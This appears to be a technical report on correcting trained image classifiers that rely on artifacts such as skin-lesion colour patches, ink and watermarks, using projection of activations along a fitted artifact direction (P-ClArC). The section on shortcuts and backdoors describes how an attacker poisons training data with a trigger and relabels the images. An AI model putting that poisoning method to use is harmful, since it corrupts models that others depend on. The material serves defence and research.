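# Removing a learned artifact from a trained classifier: projecting activations compared with correcting the input

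## The problem: a trained classifier that relies on an artifact

An image classifier, today usually a deep neural network, assigns a picture to one of several fixed classes. Training on labelled examples adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, so that its answers match the labels as often as possible. Training therefore favours any feature that helps predict the label, whether or not a human expert would accept it as a reason. If pictures of one class contain a watermark more often than pictures of other classes do, the network can learn to treat the watermark as evidence for that class. An artifact is a feature like this watermark, which correlates with a class in the training data but should not influence the prediction.

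Skin-cancer diagnosis offers a well-documented case. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) maintains a public archive of dermoscopic images, or magnified photographs of skin lesions. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) retrieved images from this archive and found coloured patches, used for colour calibration, in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. They trained a standard network, VGG16, on 80% of the images and tested it on the rest. Its specificity, the share of benign lesions it correctly classified, was 0.750 overall, but 0.999 for benign images with a patch and 0.537 for those without. Someone who saw only the overall figure would not know that the network misclassified nearly half of the benign lesions without a patch.

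The test set could not reveal the fault because it came from the same archive as the training set and contained the same correlation. This problem is common. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) explains that a network that exploits an artifact keeps its high accuracy through model selection and testing, and loses it only in a new environment where the artifact is absent or appears with a different class.

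Still, a gap between images with and without patches does not prove that the patch causes it. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, used the same archive and measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one. Their network reached 0.93 on all test images and 0.87 on those without patches. But a second network, trained only on images without patches, showed almost the same gap, 0.93 against 0.88, although it could not have learned the patch as a cue. Perhaps patches tend to appear with lesions that are plainly benign anyway, as Nauta and colleagues also suggest.

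Editing the images gives firmer evidence, since only the patch changes. Nauta and colleagues replaced the patches in benign images with computer-generated skin (inpainting), and specificity on those images fell from 0.999 to 0.788. They then pasted patches into 361 malignant images, and sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions that the network recognised, fell from 0.886 to 0.191. Inpainting the same spots caused no comparable drop, so the patch itself was responsible, not the loss of the skin it hid. The second result is more worrying because a clinic could easily photograph a melanoma next to a patch.

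Surgical ink pushes predictions the other way, toward malignant. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious lesion before a biopsy, so ink tends to accompany malignancy. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network approved in Europe as a medical device on photographs of 130 lesions, each taken with and without violet ink. The ink lowered specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%, or from about 90 of the 107 benign lesions classified correctly to 49.

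The problem persists in both data and models. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) lists hair, dark image corners, surgical ink and rulers among the artifacts in ISIC 2019, a widely used version of the archive. According to *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026), rulers appear more often beside malignant lesions because doctors tend to measure suspicious ones. The correlation therefore comes from clinical practice and not from the lesion's appearance. Models that combine vision with language behave similarly. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) added blue and purple marks to pictures of plain skin, and OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct rated malignancy as more probable. Including worked examples in the prompt removed this effect on lighter skin but not on darker skin.

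### Where a correction can act

Any layer of a network divides it into two parts. The feature extractor, the part up to the chosen layer, turns an input x into a vector of m numbers, a(x), which are the activations. The head, the part after that layer, turns the activations into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. If g stands for the head, the whole network is

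f(x) = g(a(x)).

VGG16, for example, has 13 convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, followed by three fully connected layers, which combine them into a decision. Splitting the network between these two blocks makes the convolutional layers the extractor and the fully connected layers the head. Nauta and colleagues trained only the head on skin images and kept the convolutional layers as they were after training on everyday photographs, so the extractor never learned anything about skin cancer. It detected coloured patches because it detected coloured shapes in general, and the head learned to associate them with benign lesions.

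The head's only input is a(x), so two images with identical activations get identical predictions, however different they look. If a correction gave a patched image exactly the activations it would have had without the patch, it would completely remove the patch's influence on the prediction.

An intervention can change the input, the activations or the weights. Input correction changes x before the unchanged network processes it. In the ink study, for example, the researchers cropped the marked pictures down to the lesion, and specificity rose to 97.2%. Activation correction changes the activations between the extractor and the head, so that the network computes g(c(a(x))) for some correcting function c. Projection correction does this by giving every sample the same value along one direction that represents the artifact. Retraining or fine-tuning changes the weights of the extractor, the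 head or both. This report covers input correction and activation correction, which leave the learned weights fixed.

One obvious reason to leave the weights alone is that retraining can be expensive. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) observe in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that the original training may have been extremely expensive, and that the simplest remedy, deleting all artifact samples and retraining from scratch, also discards any valid features in those samples. In the ISIC archive, it would discard almost half of the benign images. This loss is not always serious, since the network that Rieger and colleagues trained without those images did about as well as the one trained with them. Retraining also requires the training set, which a hospital that buys a classifier may never see. Even for those who own the data, cleaning it takes a good deal of manual work and may introduce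 new biases, as Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reactive Model Correction*. A correction with fixed weights usually needs only enough examples with and without the artifact to locate it.

Such a correction is also reversible. Anders and colleagues insert the projection as an extra module and leave the rest of the model unchanged, so an operator can restore the original network by removing the module if it does harm. The operator can also switch the correction on for some inputs and off for others. Fine-tuning can be undone only if someone has kept a copy of the old weights.

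### Shortcuts and backdoors

A network can learn artifacts that entered its training data by accident or that someone planted there. A shortcut artifact is accidental and occurs alongside the valid features of one or a few classes. The ISIC patches are an example, since every patched image also shows a real benign lesion. Researchers also call shortcut artifacts Clever Hans artifacts, after a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language. A backdoor trigger is a pattern that someone plants, usually with malicious intent. The attacker adds it to training images from various classes and relabels them as one target class. All the valid features in those images still point to the original class and only the trigger points to the new label, so the network can fit that label only by letting the trigger override the other features.

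Anders and colleagues showed that shortcuts and backdoors affect a network differently. They added the same grey square, three pixels wide, to images in two copies of CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday pictures. In one copy, they created a shortcut by adding the square to 25% of the airplane images and keeping the labels correct. For the backdoor, they added it to 10% of all images in the other copy and relabelled those images as airplanes. They then applied a standard backdoor test, which looks for samples that lie unusually far out along the direction in which a class's activations vary most. The test separated the backdoor samples perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0, but did hardly better than chance on the shortcut samples. A plausible explanation for this result is that a frog relabelled as an airplane differs more from the rest of the airplane class than a real airplane with a grey square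 does. Both networks had accuracies below 50% on unmodified images, but the same explanation is plausible for more accurate networks.

A shortcut's influence can also vary widely, and may be almost nil. In another experiment, Anders and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the ten handwritten digits, colouring a fifth of that digit's examples. Most of the networks learned to use the colour as a cue, but those for the digits 2 and 4 barely did. An artifact in the training data is therefore a reason to examine the network, but it doesn't show that the network relies on the artifact.

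A correction should behave differently for the two types, as two experiments by Bareeva and colleagues show. Both used synthetic images of birds and a common network, ResNet18. For the backdoor, they placed a green box in 33% of the training images of one class and changed those images' labels to the other class. The network then classified 98.8% of clean test images correctly, but only 12.1% of images with the box. For the shortcut, they scattered background objects through half of the training images of one of ten classes and left the labels unchanged. Accuracy was 93.3% on clean images and 100% on images with the objects.

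Correcting the backdoor should raise accuracy on images with the box from 12.1% towards the clean level, so success is easy to recognise. With the shortcut, accuracy is already 100% because the objects indicate the correct class. Removing their influence cannot raise accuracy, and a modest fall may simply mean that the network has lost a cue it should never have had. Detecting the benefit therefore requires images where the artifact accompanies the wrong class, or a direct measurement of how much the network uses the artifact. The correction must also preserve the valid features, which the network still uses alongside the shortcut.

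### Measuring reliance and damage

Two classes and one artifact give four groups of images, each class with and without the artifact. Accuracy is informative when it is reported separately for each group. The table gives invented results for a skin-lesion classifier on 1,000 test images, before and after a correction.

| Group | Images | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, clean | 400 | 340 (85%) | 332 (83%) |
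| Benign, with patch | 400 | 396 (99%) | 352 (88%) |
| Malignant, clean | 180 | 144 (80%) | 144 (80%) |
| Malignant, with patch | 20 | 4 (20%) | 15 (75%) |
| All | 1,000 | 884 (88.4%) | 843 (84.3%) |

Clean accuracy is the accuracy on clean samples only. It is (340 + 144) / 580, or 83.4%, before the correction and 82.1% afterwards. The difference is the damage the correction does to images that didn't need it. Artifact accuracy is the accuracy on artifact samples only. It is (396 + 4) / 420, or 95.2%, before the correction and 87.4% afterwards.

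The correction worsened these figures and overall accuracy, but it reduced the number of missed melanomas from 16 to five among the 20 that had a patch beside them. Artifact accuracy does not reflect this improvement because 400 of the 420 artifact samples belong to the class that the artifact favours.

Delzer and Bender replace overall accuracy with two other measures that reflect the improvement. Average-group accuracy is the unweighted mean of the four group accuracies, so a group of 20 counts as much as a group of 400. It rises from (85 + 99 + 80 + 20) / 4 = 71% to 81.5%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four and rises from 20% to 75%.

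Both measures depend on the rarest group, which often has very few images. In the invented table, classifying one melanoma with a patch differently changes worst-group accuracy by five percentage points. To imitate the scarcity of medical data, Delzer and Bender built validation sets of 200 images with only two in the smallest group, so that group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The ISIC archive has no malignant images with patches, so Nauta and colleagues had to create them by pasting patches onto malignant images. Their sensitivity of 0.191 is in effect the accuracy for this missing group.

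The last measure, artifact relevance, concerns the evidence behind a prediction rather than its correctness. It is calculated from an attribution heatmap, which scores each pixel's contribution to the network's output. Bareeva and colleagues produce the heatmap with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, in proportion to each neuron's contribution, until it reaches the pixels. Artifact relevance is the share of the attribution that falls on the artifact's region of the image. If the scores in a heatmap add up to 10 and those on the patch to 2.4, artifact relevance is 24%. In the bird experiments it was 28.6% for the backdoor and 5.2% for the shortcuts, which is consistent with the network relying more heavily on a trigger.

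A smaller share of the heatmap on the artifact after a correction suggests that the network uses the artifact less, even where accuracy cannot show it. The share is hard to interpret alone, because a patch that covers a tenth of the image would receive a tenth of an evenly spread heatmap. Measuring it also requires an outline of the artifact in each image. Wegley and colleagues have drawn such outlines for ISIC 2019, but some artifacts cannot be outlined. Janizek and colleagues give the example of an image's overall brightness. They add that even a heatmap centred on the right object does not show whether the network responds to the object's colour, its shape or another property.

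## Finding the artifact direction in the activations

Projection correction assumes that adding the artifact to an image shifts the activations by roughly the same vector, whatever else the image shows. The artifact direction v is a vector of length 1 that points along this shift. To estimate v, researchers collect images with and without the artifact, record the activations at the chosen layer, and fit a vector that points from the clean group to the artifact group. They often call v a concept activation vector (CAV), because the same procedure works for any concept that people can label, such as stripes.

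### Collecting artifact and clean samples

Someone first has to work out which images contain the artifact. A person can simply look through them, which is slow for an archive of 20,000 images and hopeless for one of a million. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) reduces the work by grouping images according to the evidence the network uses. Delzer and Bender describe four steps:

1. Compute an attribution heatmap for every image of one class, for example with LRP.
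2. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours. The weight of a link is exp(−‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where rᵢ and rⱼ are the two heatmaps and σ controls how fast similarity falls with distance.
3. Put these weights in a matrix S and calculate the graph Laplacian L = I − D⁻¹S, where the diagonal matrix D holds the total weight of each heatmap's links. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give every heatmap a few coordinates, which are similar for heatmaps in the same tightly linked group.
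4. Run an ordinary clustering algorithm, such as k-means, on these coordinates.

A person then looks at some images from each cluster and decides whether they share an artifact. If so, the whole cluster is labeled as having the artifact. In ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, Anders and colleagues found a cluster of garbage truck images whose heatmaps all highlighted the same watermark. To avoid inspecting every class, they ranked the classes by how clearly their clusters separated.

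Even with the ranking, finding the artifact cluster required judgement. For the class "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters held valid pictures, and the artifact, men's upper bodies, appeared only in the third. SpRAy also missed some artifacts. In the experiment with coloured digits, the network for the digit 8 often misclassified other coloured digits as 8s, but this did not show up in the clusters. Because SpRAy groups images by what the network uses, an image whose artifact the network did not use can be placed among the clean samples. Delzer and Bender found that the method worked poorly on complex features and very small groups.

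Researchers can also insert the artifact themselves. The labels are then exact, and each sample with the artifact has a clean version that shows the same scene. This works for a watermark or a coloured patch, which is easy to copy into another picture, but it hardly works for an artifact such as men's upper bodies.

### Why both groups should come from the same class

An artifact correlates with a class, so a careless comparison mixes the two. Take the ISIC patches, which occur only in benign images. Let B be the average activations of clean benign images and M those of malignant ones, and suppose that a patch adds the vector s. The average patched image is then at B + s. If the clean group contains every image without a patch, and a share q of them is malignant, its average is (1 − q)B + qM. The difference between the groups is

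(B + s) − ((1 − q)B + qM) = s + q(B − M).

In Nauta and colleagues' data, 2,506 of the 12,831 images without a patch were malignant, so q is 0.195. The estimated shift would therefore include about a fifth of the difference between benign and malignant lesions, and removing it would also remove diagnostic evidence. If only benign images are used, q is zero and the estimated shift is s.

For a backdoor, the images with and without the artifact should be matched by original class rather than by the label the attacker assigned, because a relabelled image still shows the features of its original class. Bareeva and colleagues therefore compared 1,000 images of synthetic birds from one class with 1,000 images of birds from the same class beside a green box.

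Even within one class, images with and without the artifact can differ in other ways, for example if photographers tend to place patches next to plainly benign lesions. Delzer and Bender therefore require both groups to be representative of the class. Pairs of the same image with and without the artifact come closest to meeting this condition.

### Recording and pooling the activations

A convolutional layer produces a grid of numbers for each of its channels, and each channel responds to one kind of visual pattern. The last convolutional layer of ResNet18, for example, has 512 channels, each with a 7 × 7 grid, which makes 25,088 numbers per image. DetoxAI, a Python toolkit for correcting trained classifiers, flattens all the grids into one long vector. The direction found from these vectors therefore depends on where the artifact appears in the image, which suits a watermark that is always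 in the same corner but not a band-aid that may appear anywhere.

The alternative is to pool each channel over all positions, which leaves 512 numbers. Max pooling keeps the strongest response wherever it occurs. Mean pooling averages the responses, so a small artifact that activates one of 49 positions contributes only a forty-ninth of its strength. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) uses max pooling, while Delzer and Bender treat the choice as a setting to tune.

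### Two ways to fit the direction

The older method trains a linear classifier to predict from the activations whether an image contains the artifact. Let aᵢ be the activations of sample i, and let tᵢ be +1 for an artifact sample and −1 for a clean one. A support vector machine (SVM), the usual choice, finds the weights w and the offset b that minimise

(1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − tᵢ(wᵀaᵢ + b)) + λ‖w‖.

The sum penalises samples that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and the second term keeps the weights small. The classifier direction is w, which is perpendicular to the boundary. Anders and colleagues used an SVM in this way when they introduced the projection.

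Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, reverse the prediction. They model the activations as a function of the label, a ≈ tp + c, and choose the vectors p and c that leave the smallest squared error. The solution is the pattern direction, the covariance of the activations with the label divided by the label's variance:

p = cov(a, t) / var(t) = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(tᵢ − t̄) / Σ (tᵢ − t̄)².

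Here ā and t̄ are averages over all samples. If t is 1 for artifact samples and 0 for clean ones, p is the average of the artifact samples minus the average of the clean samples. This is because the covariance is π(1 − π) times this difference, where π is the share of artifact samples, and the variance is π(1 − π), so the factor cancels. *FastCAV* (2025) instead subtracts the average of all samples from the average of the concept samples. This gives the same direction, because the overall average lies on the line between the two group averages.

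In either case, the last step is to divide the vector by its length. The projection formula subtracts v vᵀ(a − z), which is correct only if v is a unit vector. If v had length 2, the formula would subtract four times the correct amount.

A classifier direction is good for detecting the artifact in the activations, whereas a pattern direction describes how the artifact changes them. Projection correction has to undo that change, so it needs the pattern direction. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* similarly distinguishes directions that encode a concept from directions that decode it.

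### A worked example

Suppose a layer has only two activations. Changing an image's brightness raises or lowers both equally, while adding a patch raises the first by 2 and leaves the second unchanged. The true shift caused by the patch is therefore (2, 0).

| Brightness | Clean | With patch |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | (−3, −3) | (−1, −3) |
| −1 | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 3 | (3, 3) | (5, 3) |

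The clean samples average (0, 0) and the patched ones (2, 0), so the pattern is (2, 0), exactly the true shift.

A classifier cannot rely on the first activation alone, because a value of 1 can mean a bright clean image or a dark patched one. But the first activation minus the second is 0 for every clean sample and 2 for every patched one, so the boundary with the widest margin has weights proportional to (1, −1). These weights separate the samples perfectly but point 45 degrees away from the shift the patch causes, because the weight on the second activation serves only to cancel out brightness.

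This difference matters when someone uses the weights for a correction. Moving the patched samples along (1, −1) until they match the clean ones in that direction changes each of them by (−1, 1) instead of (−2, 0). The average patched sample ends at (1, 1), which keeps half of the patch's effect on the first activation and changes the second, which the patch had not affected. The head therefore receives the activations of a brighter image. With the pattern direction, the average patched sample ends at (0, 0), as it should.

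Pahde and colleagues prove the general case. They take a true shift along (1, 0) and add noise along (sin τ, cos τ), plus independent noise of variance σ² in both activations. Among weight vectors proportional to (1, w₂), the one with the least spread within each group has

w₂ = −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ).

Changing w₂ does not bring the group averages closer together, so a classifier does better with the value that reduces the spread. At τ = 45° and with almost no independent noise, w₂ is close to −1, as in the example. If σ² is 0.5, w₂ is −0.5 and the weights are still 27 degrees off. The error disappears only when the correlated noise runs exactly along the shift or at right angles to it.

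A second problem is that the direction depends on how each activation is scaled. Multiplying one activation by 1,000 multiplies its component of the pattern by 1,000 but divides its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression by 1,000.

Perfect separation is also weak evidence in high dimensions. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that logistic regression, using far more activations than samples, separated the training samples of all 148 concepts tested. Many boundaries fit such data, and *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports that the one a classifier finds depends on the random choice of samples and on randomness in training. *ConEx* (2026) uses the difference of averages because this method is more robust to perturbations.

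The pattern shares a weakness with the classifier. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) points out that both methods fit each concept separately. If rulers and surgical ink often appear in the same pictures, the difference of averages for rulers includes part of the shift that ink causes.

### Inspecting a direction

Any direction v also gives a simple detector, the score vᵀa(x), which should be high when image x contains the artifact. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* uses this score to extend a small set of labels. The researchers fit a first direction to the few known artifact samples and rank all other images by score. A person then checks the top-ranked images and corrects their labels, and the researchers refit the direction. *Reveal to Revise* (2023) starts such a process from SpRAy clusters or from the images that best represent a suspicious concept inside the network.

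A heatmap of the score shows which part of the image raises it. LRP usually starts from a class score, but here it starts at the chosen layer, where each neuron receives its activation multiplied by its component of v. These products add up to vᵀa(x). If v represents a ruler, the heatmap should highlight the ruler. Researchers can threshold the heatmap to outline the artifact, then use the outline to measure artifact relevance or cut the artifact out.

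Inspection can expose a bad direction, but it cannot confirm that a direction is accurate. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) presents such heatmaps for a network that used shirt collars as evidence about hair colour. The pattern direction picked out the collars best, while the SVM direction also highlighted unrelated features. But for three deliberately inserted artifacts, the heatmaps of all the directions looked equally convincing, although the directions differed greatly in accuracy. The worked example suggests that this happens because a detector can respond to the right object even when its direction is wrong.

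### Measuring alignment with the true shift

When researchers insert the artifact themselves, they can measure the true shift as the activations with the artifact minus the activations without it. They compare this shift with the estimated direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Dreyer and colleagues did this in VGG16 for a timestamp on photographs, extra brightness in X-rays of hands, and a nearly invisible message hidden in the pixel values of skin images. The pattern direction had a cosine above 0.9 with the average shift, while the directions from the SVM and the other classifiers stayed below 0.6. Agreement with the shifts of individual images was lower, partly because the artifact sometimes changes the image very little, as when a black timestamp falls on a dark background.

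Pahde and colleagues extended the comparison to more networks and to every convolutional layer of VGG16. They put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one of five age groups, and generated ten classes of synthetic birds, each defined by a single part such as a yellow beak. In VGG16, the pattern direction matched the true shift better than the SVM direction did at every layer for all three datasets. The SVM direction separated the groups better, so they still recommend considering classifiers for detecting concepts.

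They also deliberately mislabelled some clean images as artifact samples. The classifier directions deteriorated quickly, while the pattern direction stayed accurate because its formula normalises a difference of averages. If a share e of the supposed artifact samples are random clean images, this difference shrinks from s to (1 − e)s but keeps its direction, and normalising removes the change in length. If the mistakes are systematic, as SpRAy's may be, the direction can change.

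To test whether better alignment helps in practice, Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned the networks with a penalty on sensitivity along each direction. This method depends on the direction as much as a projection does. The table gives accuracy on ISIC 2019 when every test image carries a timestamp.

| Network | No penalty | SVM direction | Pattern direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28% | 36% | 69% |
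| ResNet50 | 51% | 68% | 71% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55% | 65% | 72% |
| Vision Transformer | 67% | 61% | 73% |

Clean accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points in any of these cases. With the X-rays, however, the SVM direction reduced the clean accuracy of VGG16 from 78% to 69%, while the pattern direction left it at 78%. The pattern direction's accuracy advantage was much smaller for real band-aids. Accuracy on images with a pasted band-aid rose from 75% to 78% with the SVM direction and to 79% with the pattern direction, but artifact relevance fell from 51% to 46% with the SVM direction and to 31% with the pattern direction.

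Bareeva and colleagues measured alignment for the projection itself, fitting each direction once to generated pairs and once to a subset of the ordinary dataset. For the skin images, they used heatmaps of the detector score to cut out real artifacts, then blended them into 1,000 clean images from the class associated with the artifact. The table shows the average cosine similarity between each direction and the shift of each pair in ResNet18.

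| Artifact | Pairs: pattern | Pairs: classifier | Subset: pattern | Subset: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green box (FunnyBirds) | 0.824 | 0.101 | 0.563 | 0.042 |
| Reflection (ISIC 2019) | 0.617 | 0.343 | 0.469 | 0.328 |
| Band-aid (ISIC 2019) | 0.406 | 0.215 | 0.166 | 0.156 |
| Skin marker (ISIC 2019) | 0.406 | 0.166 | 0.193 | 0.089 |

Even the best of these values leaves much of the shift in place. Projecting out a direction that has cosine c with an image's shift leaves √(1 − c²) of the shift's length, which is 57% at 0.824 and more than 99% at 0.101. One direction cannot match every image's shift, because the same object changes the activations differently in different scenes. For instance, the green box sometimes hides the bird's beak, so the measured shift also includes the loss of the beak. Averaging over many pairs reduces this effect on the fitted direction but not on the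 individual shifts.

The pattern's lead with generated pairs is partly built in, because the difference of averages over the pairs is the average of the shifts used as the standard. The subsets are a fairer test, and the results there are less uniform. The pattern direction was better in nine of twelve comparisons across three networks and four artifacts. The three exceptions were the skin artifacts in EfficientNet-B0. For reflections, the classifier scored 0.424 and the pattern 0.332. For band-aids and skin markers, both methods scored close to zero, so a pattern fitted to ordinary data can miss the artifact almost entirely.

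For band-aids and skin markers in ResNet18, the choice of samples mattered more than the formula. On the subsets, replacing the classifier with the pattern raised the cosine by 0.01 for band-aids and 0.10 for skin markers, while fitting the pattern to pairs raised it by a further 0.24 and 0.21. Some of that further gain may reflect a difference between pasted and real artifacts, because the standard measures the shift that a pasted band-aid causes. Pairs are worth generating when the pasted artifacts look like those in the images the network will be used on.

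## Building the projection and choosing its layer

Once researchers have an artifact direction v, the correction takes one line of algebra. Anders and colleagues introduced it as projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC). It replaces the activations a of every sample, with or without the artifact, by

h(a) = a − v vᵀ(a − z),

where z is the reference point, the average activations of clean samples. The head then calculates its scores from h(a) instead of a.

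### Deriving the formula

The correction should give every sample the value along v that clean samples have, and otherwise change its activations as little as possible. A sample with activations a has the value vᵀa along v, so the corrected activations p must satisfy vᵀp = vᵀz. Many vectors meet this condition, and the projection selects the one closest to a.

Bareeva and colleagues derive the formula for any number of artifacts in this way. For one artifact, the problem is to minimise ½‖p − a‖² subject to vᵀ(p − z) = 0. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the condition, the derivative with respect to p is p − a + λv. Setting it to zero gives

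p = a − λv,

so the closest solution differs from a only along v. Inserting this into the condition gives λ = vᵀ(a − z) / vᵀv. Since v has length 1, vᵀv equals 1 and drops out, which leaves the formula above.

In the formula, the vector a − z is the sample's difference from the clean average. Multiplying it by vᵀ gives a single number, the amount of that difference that lies along v. Multiplying this number by v turns it back into a vector, which the formula subtracts from a.

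v must be a unit vector because it appears twice in the formula, so an error in its length is applied twice. With length 1, applying the projection again changes nothing.

Anders and colleagues write the same formula as

h(a) = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz,

where I is the identity matrix. The first term deletes the sample's value along v, and the second inserts the clean value. (One passage of their paper prints the second term with a minus sign, which would give every sample the value −vᵀz. Their derivation has the correct sign.) This version also shows that z affects the result only through vᵀz. The reference point may have thousands of components, but the correction uses one number from it.

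### The two assumptions

The projection removes the artifact's effect if the artifact shifts activations along v, and it preserves the differences between clean samples if those samples do not vary along v.

Suppose that an image has activations a without the artifact and a + sv with it. Then

h(a + sv) = a + sv − v vᵀ(a − z) − sv = h(a).

Both versions of the image end up with the same activations and so get the same prediction. The size of the shift, s, can differ from image to image because it cancels out. Removing the artifact's influence requires only that the shift runs along v, regardless of where the clean samples lie.

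The projection moves a clean sample by |vᵀa − vᵀz|, its distance from the clean average along v. If all clean samples have the same value along v, as the method assumes, this distance is zero and their predictions don't change. Anders and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since it requires the network to represent all other information in directions perpendicular to v. If brightness also changes the value along v, the projection erases that part of the brightness information from every image. The average of the clean samples stays the same, but the differences between them along v disappear. If v is tilted away from the artifact's true direction, the projection leaves part of the artifact's shift in place and removes other information.

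### A worked example

Suppose that the head receives two activations. The first carries valid evidence for class A, and the second rises when the artifact is present, so v = (0, 1). In training, the artifact accompanied class A. The head calculates one score, the logit, as

a₁ + 2a₂ − 2,

and predicts class A if the logit is positive and class B otherwise. Its weights are w = (1, 2) and its bias is b = −2. Clean samples have an average of 0.2 along v, so the correction sets the second activation to 0.2.

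| Sample | Activations | Logit before | Corrected activations | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class B with artifact | (0.5, 1.2) | 0.9 | (0.5, 0.2) | −1.1 |
| Class A, clean | (2.5, 0.2) | 0.9 | (2.5, 0.2) | 0.9 |
| Class A with artifact | (2.5, 1.2) | 2.9 | (2.5, 0.2) | 0.9 |
| Class A with artifact, weak evidence | (1.2, 1.2) | 1.6 | (1.2, 0.2) | −0.4 |

Before the correction, the class-B sample with the artifact has the same logit as a clean class-A sample, because the artifact makes up for the missing evidence. The correction moves the class-B sample to the correct side of the boundary and leaves the clean sample at 0.9.

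The last row shows the drawback of removing the artifact. This sample belongs to class A, and the network classified it correctly only because of the artifact. Without the artifact, the sample's valid evidence is too weak, and the prediction changes to class B.

### Folding the correction into the weights

When the head is linear, as in the example, the correction needs no extra step at prediction time. Inserting h(a) into the logit gives

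wᵀh(a) + b = wᵀ(I − vvᵀ)a + wᵀv vᵀz + b.

This is again a linear head, with the weights and bias

w′ = w − v(vᵀw) and b′ = b + (wᵀv)(vᵀz).

In the example, wᵀv is 2. The new weights are (1, 2) − 2(0, 1) = (1, 0), and the new bias is −2 + 2 × 0.2 = −1.6. The corrected logit is a₁ − 1.6, which gives −1.1 for the class-B sample and 0.9 for the clean class-A sample, as in the table. Computing the new weights and bias requires no training.

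The original head's decision boundary is the sloping line a₁ + 2a₂ = 2, so a sample with more of the artifact needs less valid evidence to count as class A. The corrected head's boundary is the vertical line a₁ = 1.6, which does not depend on the artifact. The lines cross where a₂ is 0.2, the clean average, so a clean sample with exactly that value gets the same prediction from both heads.

In a deeper head, a fully connected layer right after the projection can absorb it in the same way, with new weights for each neuron. Other layers may not be able to. A convolution uses the same weights at every position in the image, but a direction fitted to flattened activations has a different value at each position. A rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has no weights to adjust.

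Anders and colleagues insert a separate module between two layers, which works in all these cases. DetoxAI implements it with a hook, a function that runs each time a chosen layer produces its output. The hook flattens the output, subtracts α v vᵀ(a − z) and restores the original shape. The factor α sets the strength of the projection and is normally 1. At α = 0.5, the class-B sample in the example would move only to (0.5, 0.7), and its logit would be −0.1.

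DetoxAI's hook first builds the matrix vvᵀ, which has m² entries for m activations. For the 25,088 flattened activations of ResNet18's last convolutional layer, that is 629 million entries, or about 2.5 gigabytes at four bytes each. Calculating the number vᵀ(a − z) first and then multiplying it by v gives the same result with about 50,000 multiplications per image. The hook also does not divide v by its length, so v must already have length 1 before it is passed in.

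### Choosing the reference point

Deleting the component along v, which sets z to zero, can make the network misclassify clean images. In the example, the head would then have the weights (1, 0) and the bias −2. A clean class-A sample at (1.8, 0.2) has a logit of 0.2 in the original network. With zero as the reference point, its logit falls to −0.2 and the network misclassifies it. With the clean average as the reference point, the logit stays at 0.2.

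Setting the second activation to zero causes an error on every clean sample. The head learned its bias from samples where this activation was usually around 0.2 and contributed about 0.4 to the logit, so removing it lowers all clean logits by about 0.4. In general, moving the reference point by δ along v changes every corrected logit of a linear head by (wᵀv)δ.

The clean average is the right choice for preserving clean predictions, but Anders and colleagues point out that it can leave the boundary too close to class A. Because the artifact helps identify many class-A samples during training, the network can require more valid evidence to classify the clean ones correctly than it would have without the artifact. They suggest using the average of all class-A samples, clean or not, as an alternative, although the projection then no longer preserves the clean predictions. If a fifth of class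 A has the artifact, with a value of 1.2, that average is 0.4 in the example, and the boundary moves from 1.6 to 1.2. A clean class-A sample at (1.4, 0.2), which the original network misclassifies, is now on the correct side, but any class-B sample between 1.2 and 1.6 is now on the wrong side.

Setting the reference value to the average of the artifact samples makes every sample look as if it contained the artifact. This is the basis of augmentative class artifact compensation (A-ClArC), the companion method of Anders and colleagues. Adding an artifact can be easier than removing one, because an opaque watermark destroys the pixels beneath it. But the head associates the artifact with class A. With a reference value of 1.2, the example's boundary would move to −0.4, and the logit of a clean class-B sample at (0.5, 0.2) would rise from −1.1 to 0.9. A-ClArC therefore has to retrain the head,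 which P-ClArC can leave unchanged.

According to Delzer and Bender, the head can safely be left unchanged if the artifact occurs in only one class. The learned and ideal boundaries then give the same predictions for clean samples, and the projection moves all samples to where the boundaries agree. If the artifact occurs in both classes at different rates, the learned boundary may be wrong for clean samples too, and the head may need fine-tuning. The extractor must stay frozen during fine-tuning, because training it could change the direction in which it represents the artifact and undo the correction.

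Some unwanted features have no clean state. Delzer and Bender used tissue images from two hospitals, where one hospital's images had a pink colour cast and the other's had a purple one. Neither colour is the absence of an artifact, so they had to call one clean, and they tried both options. The choice determines which hospital's activations the projection shifts and which it leaves unchanged.

### Removing several artifacts at once

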